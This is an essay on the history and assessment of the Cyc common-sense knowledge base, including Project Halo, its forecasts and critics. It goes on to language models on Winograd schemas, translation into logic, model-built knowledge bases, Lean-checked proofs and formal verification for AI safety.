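From 2000 to 2004, DARPA's next programme paid Cycorp to build tools that would let experts who were not logicians enter knowledge themselves, without an ontologist. Matthews (2004), in *KRAKEN*, describes tests in molecular biology, in criticising military plans and in analysing terrain. One of the lessons Matthews draws is "Avoid Subtle Distinctions", which is good advice for designing a form but awkward for a knowledge base whose terms depend on such distinctions. The problems in the terrain test included confusing a type of thing with a particular instance of it, as volunteers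 did with croissants.

### A chemistry exam

Project Halo was the most careful outside test of Cyc. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to know whether anyone could build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's science and answer new questions about it. In 2002 it hired three teams, from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook.

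The exam had 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement test, which American students take for university credit. One asked what sodium azide breaks down into when it inflates an air bag (sodium and nitrogen gas). The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages. A committee then checked that the translations neither added information nor left out a difficulty. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations.

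Most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness. That corresponds to a 3 on the test's five-point scale, close to the average student's 2.82 and enough for credit at many universities. SRI came slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which came slightly ahead of Cycorp.

| | Ontoprise | SRI | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | nothing | a library of general concepts | part of Cyc |
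| Multiple choice, correct | about 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Time for the whole exam | 2 hours | 5 hours | over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 9 minutes | 30 minutes | about 27 hours |

Cycorp lost some marks because of how its system handled multiple-choice questions. The system first tried to prove one answer and, if that failed, tried to disprove the others. Sometimes this left two possible answers, which earned no marks. On questions that asked for a worked answer, Cycorp did slightly better than the other two teams.

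Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the team could not show any measurable advantage from the additional knowledge, even on questions that called for a little common sense. Ontoprise started from scratch and answered the questions with 345 axioms. The extra knowledge also slowed Cycorp's system, which in the final versions took 180 times as long as Ontoprise's.

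The organisers traced every lost mark to a cause. Often a team had encoded something wrongly, left out an assumption or chosen the wrong level of generality. SRI had four chemists to catch such mistakes, and the other two teams said afterwards that they would use chemists this way next time. Explanations were another weakness. Cyc could put any step of its reasoning into English, including every step of the arithmetic, and some of its answers ran to more than 16 pages. The graders rarely found a mistake in these explanations, but complained that the chemistry was hard to find.

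All three systems failed badly on a few questions. In one, they had to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. They could use both numbers correctly, so they had the knowledge they needed, but they had no method for comparing them. In another, the usual formula wrongly made a very dilute acid alkaline, and the systems had to explain what had gone wrong. This required reasoning about the limits of their own formula.

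Ambiguity can explain very little of this, because chemists define their terms about as carefully as anyone does, and people had already translated the questions out of English. The teams still had trouble with modelling, and Cyc was slow.

The cost was about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team. At that price a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. The organisers accepted that nobody could build a Digital Aristotle until the cost fell sharply.

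### Choosing from a menu

Cyc also had paying users. Until 2001, the search engine Lycos used it to work out which sense of an ambiguous search term a user meant. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline was paying for work that year. A product called CycSecure looked for weaknesses in computer networks. Two later applications are better documented.

The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, described terrorist groups, their members, finances and tactics, and individual attacks. Experts entered half a million assertions into it through forms. Intelligence analysts could query it and get an explanation with each answer.

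The other was a system for heart researchers at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, who needed to find patients for studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives one of their queries, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is an opening that a surgeon cuts in the sac around the heart to drain fluid. Everyone has bacteria, and "after" could mean ten years later, so the researcher presumably wants patients who developed an infection soon after the operation.

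Lenat, Michael Witbrock and colleagues described the method in "Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries" (2010). It goes roughly like this:

1. Cyc translates the parts of the query it recognises into fragments of CycL with blanks in them, such as "x is a patient" and "y happened after z".
2. It uses medical knowledge and common sense to rule out combinations that make no sense. An operation can't be a patient, for example.
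3. Often only one way of joining the fragments is left. If not, the researcher chooses the intended meaning.
4. Cyc turns the result into a series of database searches and combines what they return.

The clinic also came to rely on it for routine work, running 275 queries every quarter to produce figures for the professional body of heart and chest surgeons. To build the system, the team had extended Cyc by about 2%. At Cyc's size in 2009, that is roughly 80,000 assertions, about as many as for the Strait of Hormuz.

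In both applications, people chose the intended meaning of an ambiguous term from a menu, whether they were filling in a form for the terrorism project or writing a query as researchers at the clinic. This is good design, because a surgeon knows what she meant by "after" and can choose in a second. Cyc's common-sense knowledge was also useful for keeping the menus short. But the knowledge pump needed Cyc to read millions of sentences without their writers there to choose the meanings.

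### Forecasts and outcomes

Lenat gave dates, or at least stages, for most of his forecasts. Some appeared earlier in this report, but they are easier to judge together.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | other programs will draw on Cyc from the mid-1990s | a few did, mostly in projects with Cycorp's own staff |
| 1991 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, then learning mainly by reading | about 1 million assertions in 1995, nearly all written by people |
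| 1997 | common sense, then English, then learning alone would give a program like HAL in the film *2001* | people still approved each new axiom in 2023 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions would match what a typical person knows | about 30 million in 2023 |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done | no sign since of learning without people |

The jacket of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book credited them with the second edition of *The Ontological Engineer's Handbook*, dated 1997. No edition of the handbook has been published. They later explained that the credit was the publisher's joke, but said that something like it was exactly what the field needed.

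The 2016 statement is the most interesting because it removes the excuse that Cyc was unfinished. Lenat told *MIT Technology Review* that "the doneness of Cyc" was part of the reason for Lucid, a new company that was going to sell Cyc to businesses. He meant that most of the remaining work was in specialist subjects such as finance or cancer medicine. The following year Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions, a quarter of what he had thought necessary in 2001.

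Lucid's chief executive, Michael Stewart, told the magazine that for each customer his staff interviewed experts and went through the company's documents, as people had done to build expert systems in the 1970s. If Cyc's common sense was nearly complete, much of this work should have been unnecessary. One of his examples was a possible case of insider trading, in which Cyc used an old organisation chart to work out that two people had once sat next to each other and therefore knew each other. The inference is sensible and probably useful to a bank, but somebody had to write the rule and supply the chart.

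### OpenCyc and Cycorp after Lenat

Cycorp first released OpenCyc in 2002, with 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts. It later released ResearchCyc, which researchers could use under licence. The last release of OpenCyc, in June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, notes that these facts were mostly taxonomic, meaning they placed things in categories. ResearchCyc had about 5 million facts.

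Cycorp closed OpenCyc around March 2017, saying that releasing part of Cyc had led to diverging versions and that technical people generally mistook the part for the whole. The complaint is reasonable, since categories without most of the rules give a poor idea of what Cyc was for. But closing OpenCyc left outsiders with even less information for judging Cyc. According to Liu, Cycorp had already removed most of the public information about Cyc around 2015, when it turned to commercial customers.

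Lenat died on 31 August 2023. Little about Cycorp has become public since. Its description of the Cyc platform was still online in April 2026, and the latest release on public record is version 6.1, from November 2017. Liu reports that before 2010 about half of Cycorp's money probably came from the military and intelligence agencies, and that since 2016 all of it has come from commercial work. Nothing suggests that the company is in financial trouble or has resumed trying to build a program that learns for itself.

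### Verdicts

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos gave the harshest well-known verdict in 2015, when he called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". He argued, correctly, that it needed an endless supply of hand-written knowledge and could not develop by itself. Davis, who has worked on common-sense reasoning in logic for most of his career, points out that Domingos thinks little of knowledge-based methods of any kind, but adds that people who use such methods mostly share his opinion of Cyc.

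Davis's own position is more careful. He and Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. A year later he found that Cyc's developers had published no full description of it since 1990, and only an "astonishingly small" number of worked examples, most of which involved little more than reasoning about categories. He thought outsiders could be certain only that Cyc's customers must be reasonably satisfied, because they had paid the bills for 30 years. He found it hard to draw any conclusion from that without knowing what they used Cyc for.

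He proposed having four or five experts examine Cyc over a couple of years with Cycorp's help. For each inference that Cyc ought to make, they would ask whether it had the necessary knowledge. If it did and still failed, they would find out whether its methods were too weak, the search took too long, or it chose a wrong answer over the right one. This would have separated several of the causes people blame for Cyc's results. Nobody has published such an evaluation.

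*Obituary for Cyc* goes further than Davis. Liu concludes that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came, and that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. All the commercial uses Liu could identify relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell, and Liu found no sign that common sense had given Cycorp an edge. The Cleveland Clinic's query system is a partial exception because common sense helped it interpret questions, though a simpler system might have met the customers' needs.

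In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland examined how Lenat and Guha dealt with four old problems: what substances are, what causes are, how to reason with inconsistent beliefs, and how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged. He found their solutions disappointing. Lenat could answer that he had wanted theories that work in common cases and had never claimed to settle the philosophy. But Copeland's criticism matters where ontologists need a shared answer, as they did for the bronze statue.

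Former employees have described Cycorp on internet forums. One, who spent two summers there, came away convinced that formal logic is a poor model of human thought. Another recalled that Lenat's arguments had won him over at first, and described a "reality distortion field" around the management, kept up partly by the managers' sincere belief. These writers may not be typical, and their names and dates are hard to check, but their accounts fit with Lenat's public statements, which sound sincere.

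Cyc also had serious defenders. In a 2003 talk, Minsky complained that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s and named Lenat as the only researcher who had committed himself to the enormous task of building common sense. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson said Lenat's central idea, that programs learn slowly because they know so little, was plausible. He argued that any project of this size would attract complaints about its particular choices, but somebody had to start somewhere. He added that no other source came close to Cyc in size and integration.

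Both of them had good reason to defend the attempt. In 1984 nobody knew how much hand-written common sense a program would need, and the only way to find out was to write a lot of it. But Hanson thought Cyc held so small a fraction of common sense that it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI anytime soon. He also made a testable prediction that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own notation.

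By 2016 this had hardly happened. Davis observed that researchers who needed knowledge about the world turned to WordNet, Wikipedia, ConceptNet or almost anything else. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica, a mathematics program, and trying to extract formulas from Wikipedia articles. The Northwestern group that built NextKB is the clearest exception.

Cycorp has answered its critics by pointing out that it stayed in business. Lenat said in 2014 that the company had no debt or outside investors, and had kept a low profile mostly on purpose. Very few AI companies of the 1980s and 1990s could say the same. This is good evidence that Cyc was useful to somebody, but ordinary software can be useful too, and Lenat had set a different standard for the project.

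### Too small, too secret or too isolated

Some of Cyc's sympathisers think the approach was sound but the project was too small. Pratt's visit supports them, because an ontologist could have typed in everything he found missing. So does the need for tens of thousands of new assertions in each application. But Halo is strong evidence against size as the main cause, because a knowledge base a hundred times larger than its rivals' did no better and took far longer. If Cyc did need another 70 million assertions, Lenat was also badly wrong in 2016 about how close it was to finished.

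Secrecy was also a problem. Goetz and Sandvik (1994) exchanged complaints and hopes about Cyc on a discussion group. Cyc was free, but only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Phil Goetz had been waiting about seven months for the forms. That is only one person's experience, but it fits a pattern that began with AM, whose code Lenat never released. After his death, people found the code of both AM and Eurisko in backups from Stanford's AI laboratory. Secrecy explains why so little evidence exists, but not why Cyc failed to learn inside Cycorp, where the staff had access to everything.

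The argument from isolation is that other researchers would have noticed mistakes, found better methods and built things that Cycorp never thought of. They might have, but Cycorp was less isolated than its reputation suggests, since it worked with more than a dozen groups in DARPA's programmes. When researchers could download a free version of Cyc, most of them stayed with simpler resources. Some found Cyc hard to learn, and by Davis's account the company had put comparatively little effort into making it easier. But the free version lacked most of Cyc's rules, so its poor reception is weak evidence of how useful other researchers would have found them.

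Cycorp's secrecy matters most for the question of ambiguous terms. Davis assumed that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true, since people had written them by hand, but he raised one doubt in a footnote. If ontologists had used the same symbol inconsistently, one assertion might be true on one reading of it, and another only on a slightly different reading. Each assertion would look correct by itself, and only a very careful analysis, with the full set of axioms and the help of the people who wrote them, would reveal the problem. Cycorp has never published such an analysis, and no outsider has been able to do one.

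## 2018 to 2026: language models, common sense and formal logic

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict words. Unlike Cyc, it doesn't have to limit a word to one meaning, because it has no single symbol for the word.

In 2018 Gunning still called common sense an unsolved problem, but he thought word embeddings had improved the prospects of solving it. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Early embeddings gave each word only one vector, so the vector for "bank" combined the meanings of lender and riverside. Language models from 2018 onwards, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

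### A vector for each use of "person"

Here is a much simplified example. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, one that is high for words about law and one that is high for words about bodies. "Person" starts at (0.5, 0.5), "court" at (1, 0) and "nurse" at (0, 1). The model replaces the vector for "person" with a weighted average of the vectors in the sentence. Each word i gets a score sᵢ for how relevant it is to "person", and its weight is

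`wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))`

so that the weights add up to 1. In "The court fined the person", suppose "court" and "person" have equal scores and the other words have negligible ones. The new vector for "person" is

`0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.75, 0.25)`

In "The nurse weighed the person", the same calculation gives (0.25, 0.75). In "The court told the nurse to weigh the person", with three equal weights, it gives (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither the legal use nor the medical one.

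Real models use thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning. They add the average to the old vector instead of replacing it, and repeat the process through dozens of layers. During training they learn how to compute the scores.

This process doesn't require a list of senses, so nobody has to decide how many senses "person" has. The training text could include writing by both the biologist and the lawyer who disagreed about Acme without causing a contradiction, because they use "person" alongside different words.

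The drawback is that nobody can look up which sense of "person" a model is using. If that sense drifts over a long argument, no constraint or comment will reveal the change. Cyc's engine, by contrast, treated every use of a symbol as having the same meaning, even when the axiom writers had changed its sense.

### Trophies and suitcases

The example about the police and the protestors closely resembles one in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such sentence pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small". "It" refers to the suitcase, but if "small" becomes "large", "it" refers to the trophy.

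*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing Winograd schemas. The two sentences in a schema may differ only in a word or two, and both must sound natural. Knowing which words can go together must not be enough to work out what the pronoun refers to. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule because pills can't be pregnant. The rule excluded the cases that Cyc's constraints handled best.

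A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Always picking the nearest noun works no better than guessing, because it is right for one sentence in the pair and wrong for the other. A program that guesses should get half the answers right, while people get about 95%.

The test's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, argued that a program clearly has serious gaps in its understanding if it gets the answers wrong. This is reasonable, but a program that gets them right may still have gaps.

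Lenat also saw sentences like these as evidence of real understanding. In *WWTS (What Would Turing Say?)*, Lenat (2016) wrote that the field needed, more than ever, a good test of whether a program was intelligent. A year later, in *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, he gave the example "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch". Sam stole the lunch, but if "because" is changed to "so", Fred did. Lenat argued that readers work this out from what they know about people, so quickly that they don't notice. They can also infer that Fred probably didn't find out until he went to get his lunch. If the next sentence is "Their teacher just sighed", they infer that Fred and Sam are at school.

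The only contest based on the test took place in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts, and the best, a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge, but their builders had supplied only what the test's published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new examples.

Language models soon did much better. The table combines figures from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), *WinoWhat* (2025), and work by Kocijan and colleagues. People score 94% on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar sentences.

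| Year | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | best contest entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | first program to beat chance on the schemas | Winograd schemas | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Kocijan and colleagues' model | Winograd schemas | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | a version of the model RoBERTa | Winograd schemas | 90.1% |
| 2019 | the best model in the original paper | WinoGrande | 79.1% |
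| 2023 | GPT-4 | WinoGrande | 87.5% |

The simplest way to use a language model on a Winograd schema is to write out both readings and compare the probabilities the model assigns them. "The trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too large" should get a higher probability than the same sentence with "the suitcase is too large". The best systems of 2019 also had extra training on similar sentences.

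Some of the schemas were easier than their writers intended. Of the 273 sentences most researchers use, 37 can be answered from common word patterns. For example, people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, close to the 2018 program's score. But to score 90%, it would also need to get about 89% of the other 236 right.

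Other researchers argued that some answers had leaked into the training text and that the scoring was too lenient. When they corrected for these problems, scores fell significantly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the test would produce clever tricks instead of understanding, and Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right. Their conclusion was fair for the models of 2019, which could do little else, but it is much less convincing for later models that also write programs and prove theorems.

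GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score does not show how well current models perform. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), developers now evaluate their flagship models mainly on long practical tasks instead of fixed sets of questions.

These results are a problem for Lenat's knowledge pump, because language models start with no hand-written common sense. Predicting words in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime was enough to get them started. Nobody needs to write down that large things don't fit into small containers, because thousands of sentences about luggage, furniture and shoes already reflect this fact.

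### What models still get wrong

Recent tests have found language models making mistakes that few people would make. In a puzzle that circulated in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away, and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is usually good advice for a short trip, but here the car has to get there too. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), which takes its title from the wrong answer, measures whether models take account of such hidden constraints.

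A model that gives this answer may well be able to explain, if asked, that the car has to be there to be washed. If so, the knowledge is available but the model doesn't use it in its answer. Cyc often failed in a similar way, when an answer followed from its axioms but its engine didn't find it in time.

Other tests use the probabilities that models assign to sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that these probabilities don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, gives an example in which a model's output implied that "a person breathing" was highly plausible but "a dentist breathing" was implausible. Even a small knowledge base would avoid this mistake, since its default facts about people would also apply to dentists.

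A low probability is weaker evidence than a wrong answer, though. People rarely write that dentists breathe, so a model may assign the phrase a low probability and still answer correctly when asked whether dentists breathe.

Models have improved quickly at harder reasoning. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares them with people on a test styled after a detective game. GPT-4o, from 2024, did better than an estimated 15% of people, and GPT-5, from 2025, did better than 98%. The models' remaining mistakes are uneven, and people can't predict them from what they would find difficult themselves.

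### Joining Cyc to a language model

In July 2023, a month before Lenat died, Lenat and Marcus argued that a trustworthy general AI would need both language models and formal logic. They thought chatbots were mostly "remembering and espousing" and struggled with most of the sixteen capabilities they had listed for such an AI. For example, ChatGPT had answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It had also invented a convincing medical article when a doctor asked for a source.

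They proposed five ways for Cyc and a language model to work together:

1. Each could argue against the other's statements, to catch false ones.
2. Cyc could deduce millions or billions of obvious truths for training future models, such as that people believe cats can breathe. It could also remove false statements from the training text.
3. The model could translate English into CycL, and Cyc could correct the result and add it to the knowledge base.
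4. Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation, for the model to put into English.
5. Cyc could look for explanations of patterns that statistics had found. It had already done this for links between patients' mutations and their diseases, by searching for a chain of biological causes that could be checked against other data.

The third proposal came closest to Lenat's original plan for a system that learns by reading. He and Marcus had asked GPT-3 to translate a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and went on to give a place and a date. The answer looked impressive at first, but it ended with

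`(touched ?object ?date)`

which has the date doing the touching. The formula also left out "you" and used several predicates wrongly. Still, Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might find it easier to repair a garbled formula than to translate the English sentence from scratch. Cyc could also translate its own assertions into English and give the model both versions to learn from.

This was a sensible plan, since the project had lacked a better translator than Cyc's own parser. But the model has to replace its many vectors for "person" with a single formal term, such as `#$Person`, so it has to make the choice that ontologists used to make. If Cyc then tests the new assertion against axioms that use `#$Person` in different senses, it may reject a good translation or accept a bad one.

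The second proposal might have had little effect. Lenat and Marcus estimated that the internet contained ten trillion sentences, so a billion deduced truths would increase the text by only 0.01%. Later models became much better at common sense without Cyc's help, and Cycorp has apparently published no results from a combined system.

By late 2026, some of the weaknesses are gone. Leading models routinely answer questions like the one about Romeo, and they can carry out far longer reasoning than Cyc was known for, including proofs of major theorems.

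Invented answers remain a problem, though much more for some models than for others. Lenat and Marcus's point about explanations also still applies. Cyc's explanation of an answer lists the axioms it used, while a language model's explanation is more generated text, which may or may not describe how the model reached the answer.

### From English to logic

Other researchers have combined language models with theorem provers without using Cyc. Much of this work uses FOLIO, which Simeng Han and colleagues released in 2022. It is a collection of short English arguments with translations into first-order logic. The task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, given the premises.

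LINC, which Theo Olausson and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to translate the premises and conclusion into logic. A theorem prover called Prover9 then tries to prove or disprove the conclusion. The system repeats both steps several times and takes the most common result. With GPT-4, LINC did about as well on FOLIO as GPT-4 did when reasoning in English.

The prover's steps are reliable, so most errors come from the translation. *LOGICPO* (2025) lists 122 errors that Logic-LM, a similar system that used GPT-3.5, made on FOLIO. Of these, 84 were grammatical, meaning that the formula broke the rules of the formal language. The other 38, or 31%, were errors of meaning. In 20 of them the translation got stated information wrong, and in 18 it lost information that the English only implied. With further training, the researchers' own models made 83% fewer grammatical errors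 than Logic-LM. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) guides the translation with a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a formula fit together.

Correct grammar doesn't ensure that a model uses the same predicate for the same idea. Suppose it translates "Everyone who works is tired" and "Ann has a job" as

`∀x (works(x) ⇒ tired(x))`

`hasJob(Ann)`

The prover can't conclude that Ann is tired, because nothing connects `works` with `hasJob`. *LOGICPO* found that models often use different symbols for the same meaning from one sentence to the next, and the prover then returns "uncertain". This is the reverse of ambiguity, where one symbol has two meanings and the prover draws false conclusions.

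*Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much the choice of predicates matters. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly old model, translated 55% of sentences correctly without a list of predicates and 70% with an imperfect list, so the list removed a third of the errors. Not all of those errors were inconsistencies, because a list also shows how finely to divide the sentence. Without a list, a model might write `ProtectFromRain` as a single predicate, which hides that the sentence is about rain.

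Models can have trouble even with nearly identical names. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to name predicates in learned rules, including predicates that rule-learning programs invent. Some models treated "lessThan" and "less than" as different names even when told to treat them as equal, so the researchers had to standardise the names by hand.

None of these figures isolates the effect of ambiguous words. Test problems are also short and self-contained, so the same word seldom appears in two different senses within one problem. This would be much more likely in a knowledge base built from millions of separate translations.

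One way to check a translation is to reverse it. *QMFOL* (2026) starts with problems in logic, has a language model translate them into English and back, and uses a theorem prover to check the result, because a small mistake can change whether the conclusion follows. But if the model translates `Person` as "person" and then "person" as `Person`, the check succeeds whichever sense of "person" the writer had in mind.

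### Knowledge bases that models write

Researchers in Dresden have reversed Lenat's plan. They used language models, which had already learned from text, to write a knowledge base. Their project, GPTKB, started with one person, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program prompts a model for facts about him in the form of triples, picks out the people, places and things those facts mention, and repeats the process for each of them.

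*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first full run produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500, or about 29,000 triples per dollar. Cyc's assertions had cost about $7 each by 2023. At that speed, the program would produce as many triples as Cyc has assertions, 30 million, in about eight hours. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a $14,000 run of similar size with a stronger model, GPT-4.1.

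These versions mostly identified things by name, so facts about the city of Munich could get mixed with facts about the 2005 film *Munich*. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) gave each thing a number and a short description. When the model mentions "Munich" again, the program shows it the new triple and the descriptions of similar entries. The model then matches the name to one of them, creates a new entry or leaves the match undecided.

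The result has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. Hu and colleagues checked samples of 100 cases for each kind of decision:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| treating two uses of the same name as one thing | 98% |
| keeping two things with the same name apart | 100% |
| treating two different names as one thing | 91% |
| leaving no duplicate under a similar name | 95% |

People judged 94.5% of a sample of triples to be true. An automatic judge put the figure at 92.8% when given a description of what each triple was about, and at 80% without it. The triples were the same in both tests, so the 12.8-point drop shows how much an assertion can depend on unstated context.

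These are names, like those of the two National Liberation Armies, and names are easier to separate than the senses of "person". GPTKB 2.0 also has more than 200,000 relations, nearly 14 times as many as Cyc had in 2004. Anyone writing general rules would have to find out which relations mean the same thing.

The triples are simple facts, like those in Wikidata, so the project provides little evidence about whether a language model could write Cyc's rules. It is mainly useful for searching and checking what a model outputs as fact. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) extends the approach to any language model and any topic.

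### What Lean checks

Formal reasoning by AI has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Mathematicians use ambiguous words too. "Normal", for instance, has different meanings for a subgroup, a number and a line meeting a surface. But each sense has an exact definition, so giving each one its own formal term removes the ambiguity.

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however convincing the proof looks.

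On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by its AI, and The New York Times covered the result in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, and many algorithms do better. The hypothesis was that, for some δ above zero, no algorithm can solve the problem in about 2^(δn) steps, so the time needed still grows exponentially with n.

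The refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026).

Lean guarantees that such a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement says what its writer meant. The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it did for the Swedes' king and mothers. Let `fast(A, δ)` mean that algorithm A solves 3-SAT in about 2^(δn) steps, and let δ stand for any number above zero:

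`∀δ ∃A fast(A, δ)`

`∃A ∀δ fast(A, δ)`

The upper line allows a different algorithm for each δ, while the lower line requires a single algorithm for all of them. Either would refute the hypothesis, but the lower line is a stronger claim. Lean can check a proof of either, but the check doesn't show which one the writer intended.

The definitions need checking too. If someone defined an algorithm so loosely that it could do any calculation in one step, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless. Even familiar symbols can have unexpected meanings. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include −1. Someone who forgets this can write a formal statement that differs from the one in the textbook.

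This check takes much less work than checking a long proof, since a reader needs to examine only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. For 3-SAT, computer scientists had agreed for decades on what counts as an algorithm and a step. People who write axioms about `HumanBeing` have no such agreement to compare their axioms with, and a proof checker can't supply one.

### Proving that a system does no harm

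Some researchers want AI systems to come with similar guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification states a property the system should have, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property according to the world model.

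This is easiest to picture for a narrow task, such as controlling an insulin pump. The world model would describe how insulin affects blood sugar, and the specification could require blood sugar to stay within a certain range. Doctors might disagree about the range, but everyone would know what the specification meant.

A general assistant would need a specification more like "never harm a person":

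`∀a ∀x ((action(a) ∧ Person(x)) ⇒ ¬harms(a, x))`

Defining `Person` again raises the questions about embryos, brain-dead patients and companies, and `harms` is at least as difficult to define. Lenat and Marcus mention a doctor who snaps a dislocated shoulder back into place, which hurts but helps the patient. It is also unclear whether a system harms a shopkeeper by recommending a cheaper shop. If the definition of harm is too broad, the verifier will reject nearly every useful action. If it is too narrow, the verifier can correctly prove that a system is safe under that definition even though the system does things most people would call harmful.

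For Dalrymple and colleagues, the level of detail in a world model depends on the specification, and the model need not be complete. Where possible, it should allow for more effects than will actually occur. This helps when an action's effects are uncertain, but it doesn't determine which effects count as harm.

The guarantee also depends on the world model being right. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The overall chance of harm could then be about 1%, or 10,000 times the proven limit. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), saying that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that sufficiently accurate models of things like the human body are out of reach for now.

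One response is to have systems learn their world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to use. The agents would also detect and correct departures from the intended specification. With this approach, people could avoid writing the model by hand the way Cyc's ontologists did, but somebody would still have to work out which of the learned symbols, if any, corresponds to harm.
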